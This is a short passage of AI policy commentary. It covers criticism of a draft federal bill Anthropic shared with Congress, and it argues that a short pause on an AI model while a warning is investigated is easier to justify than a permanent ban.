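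The harder dispute is over the power to stop a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports criticism of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the bill would override much state law and appeared to set "an enormously high bar" before the executive could block the development or deployment of an AI system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall safety record. A high bar makes sense for a permanent ban but is hard to justify for a pause of a few weeks while investigators examine a specific warning. If the warning proves false, the developer can resume, but if a model that is not paused causes a catastrophe in those weeks, the damage may be irreversible.
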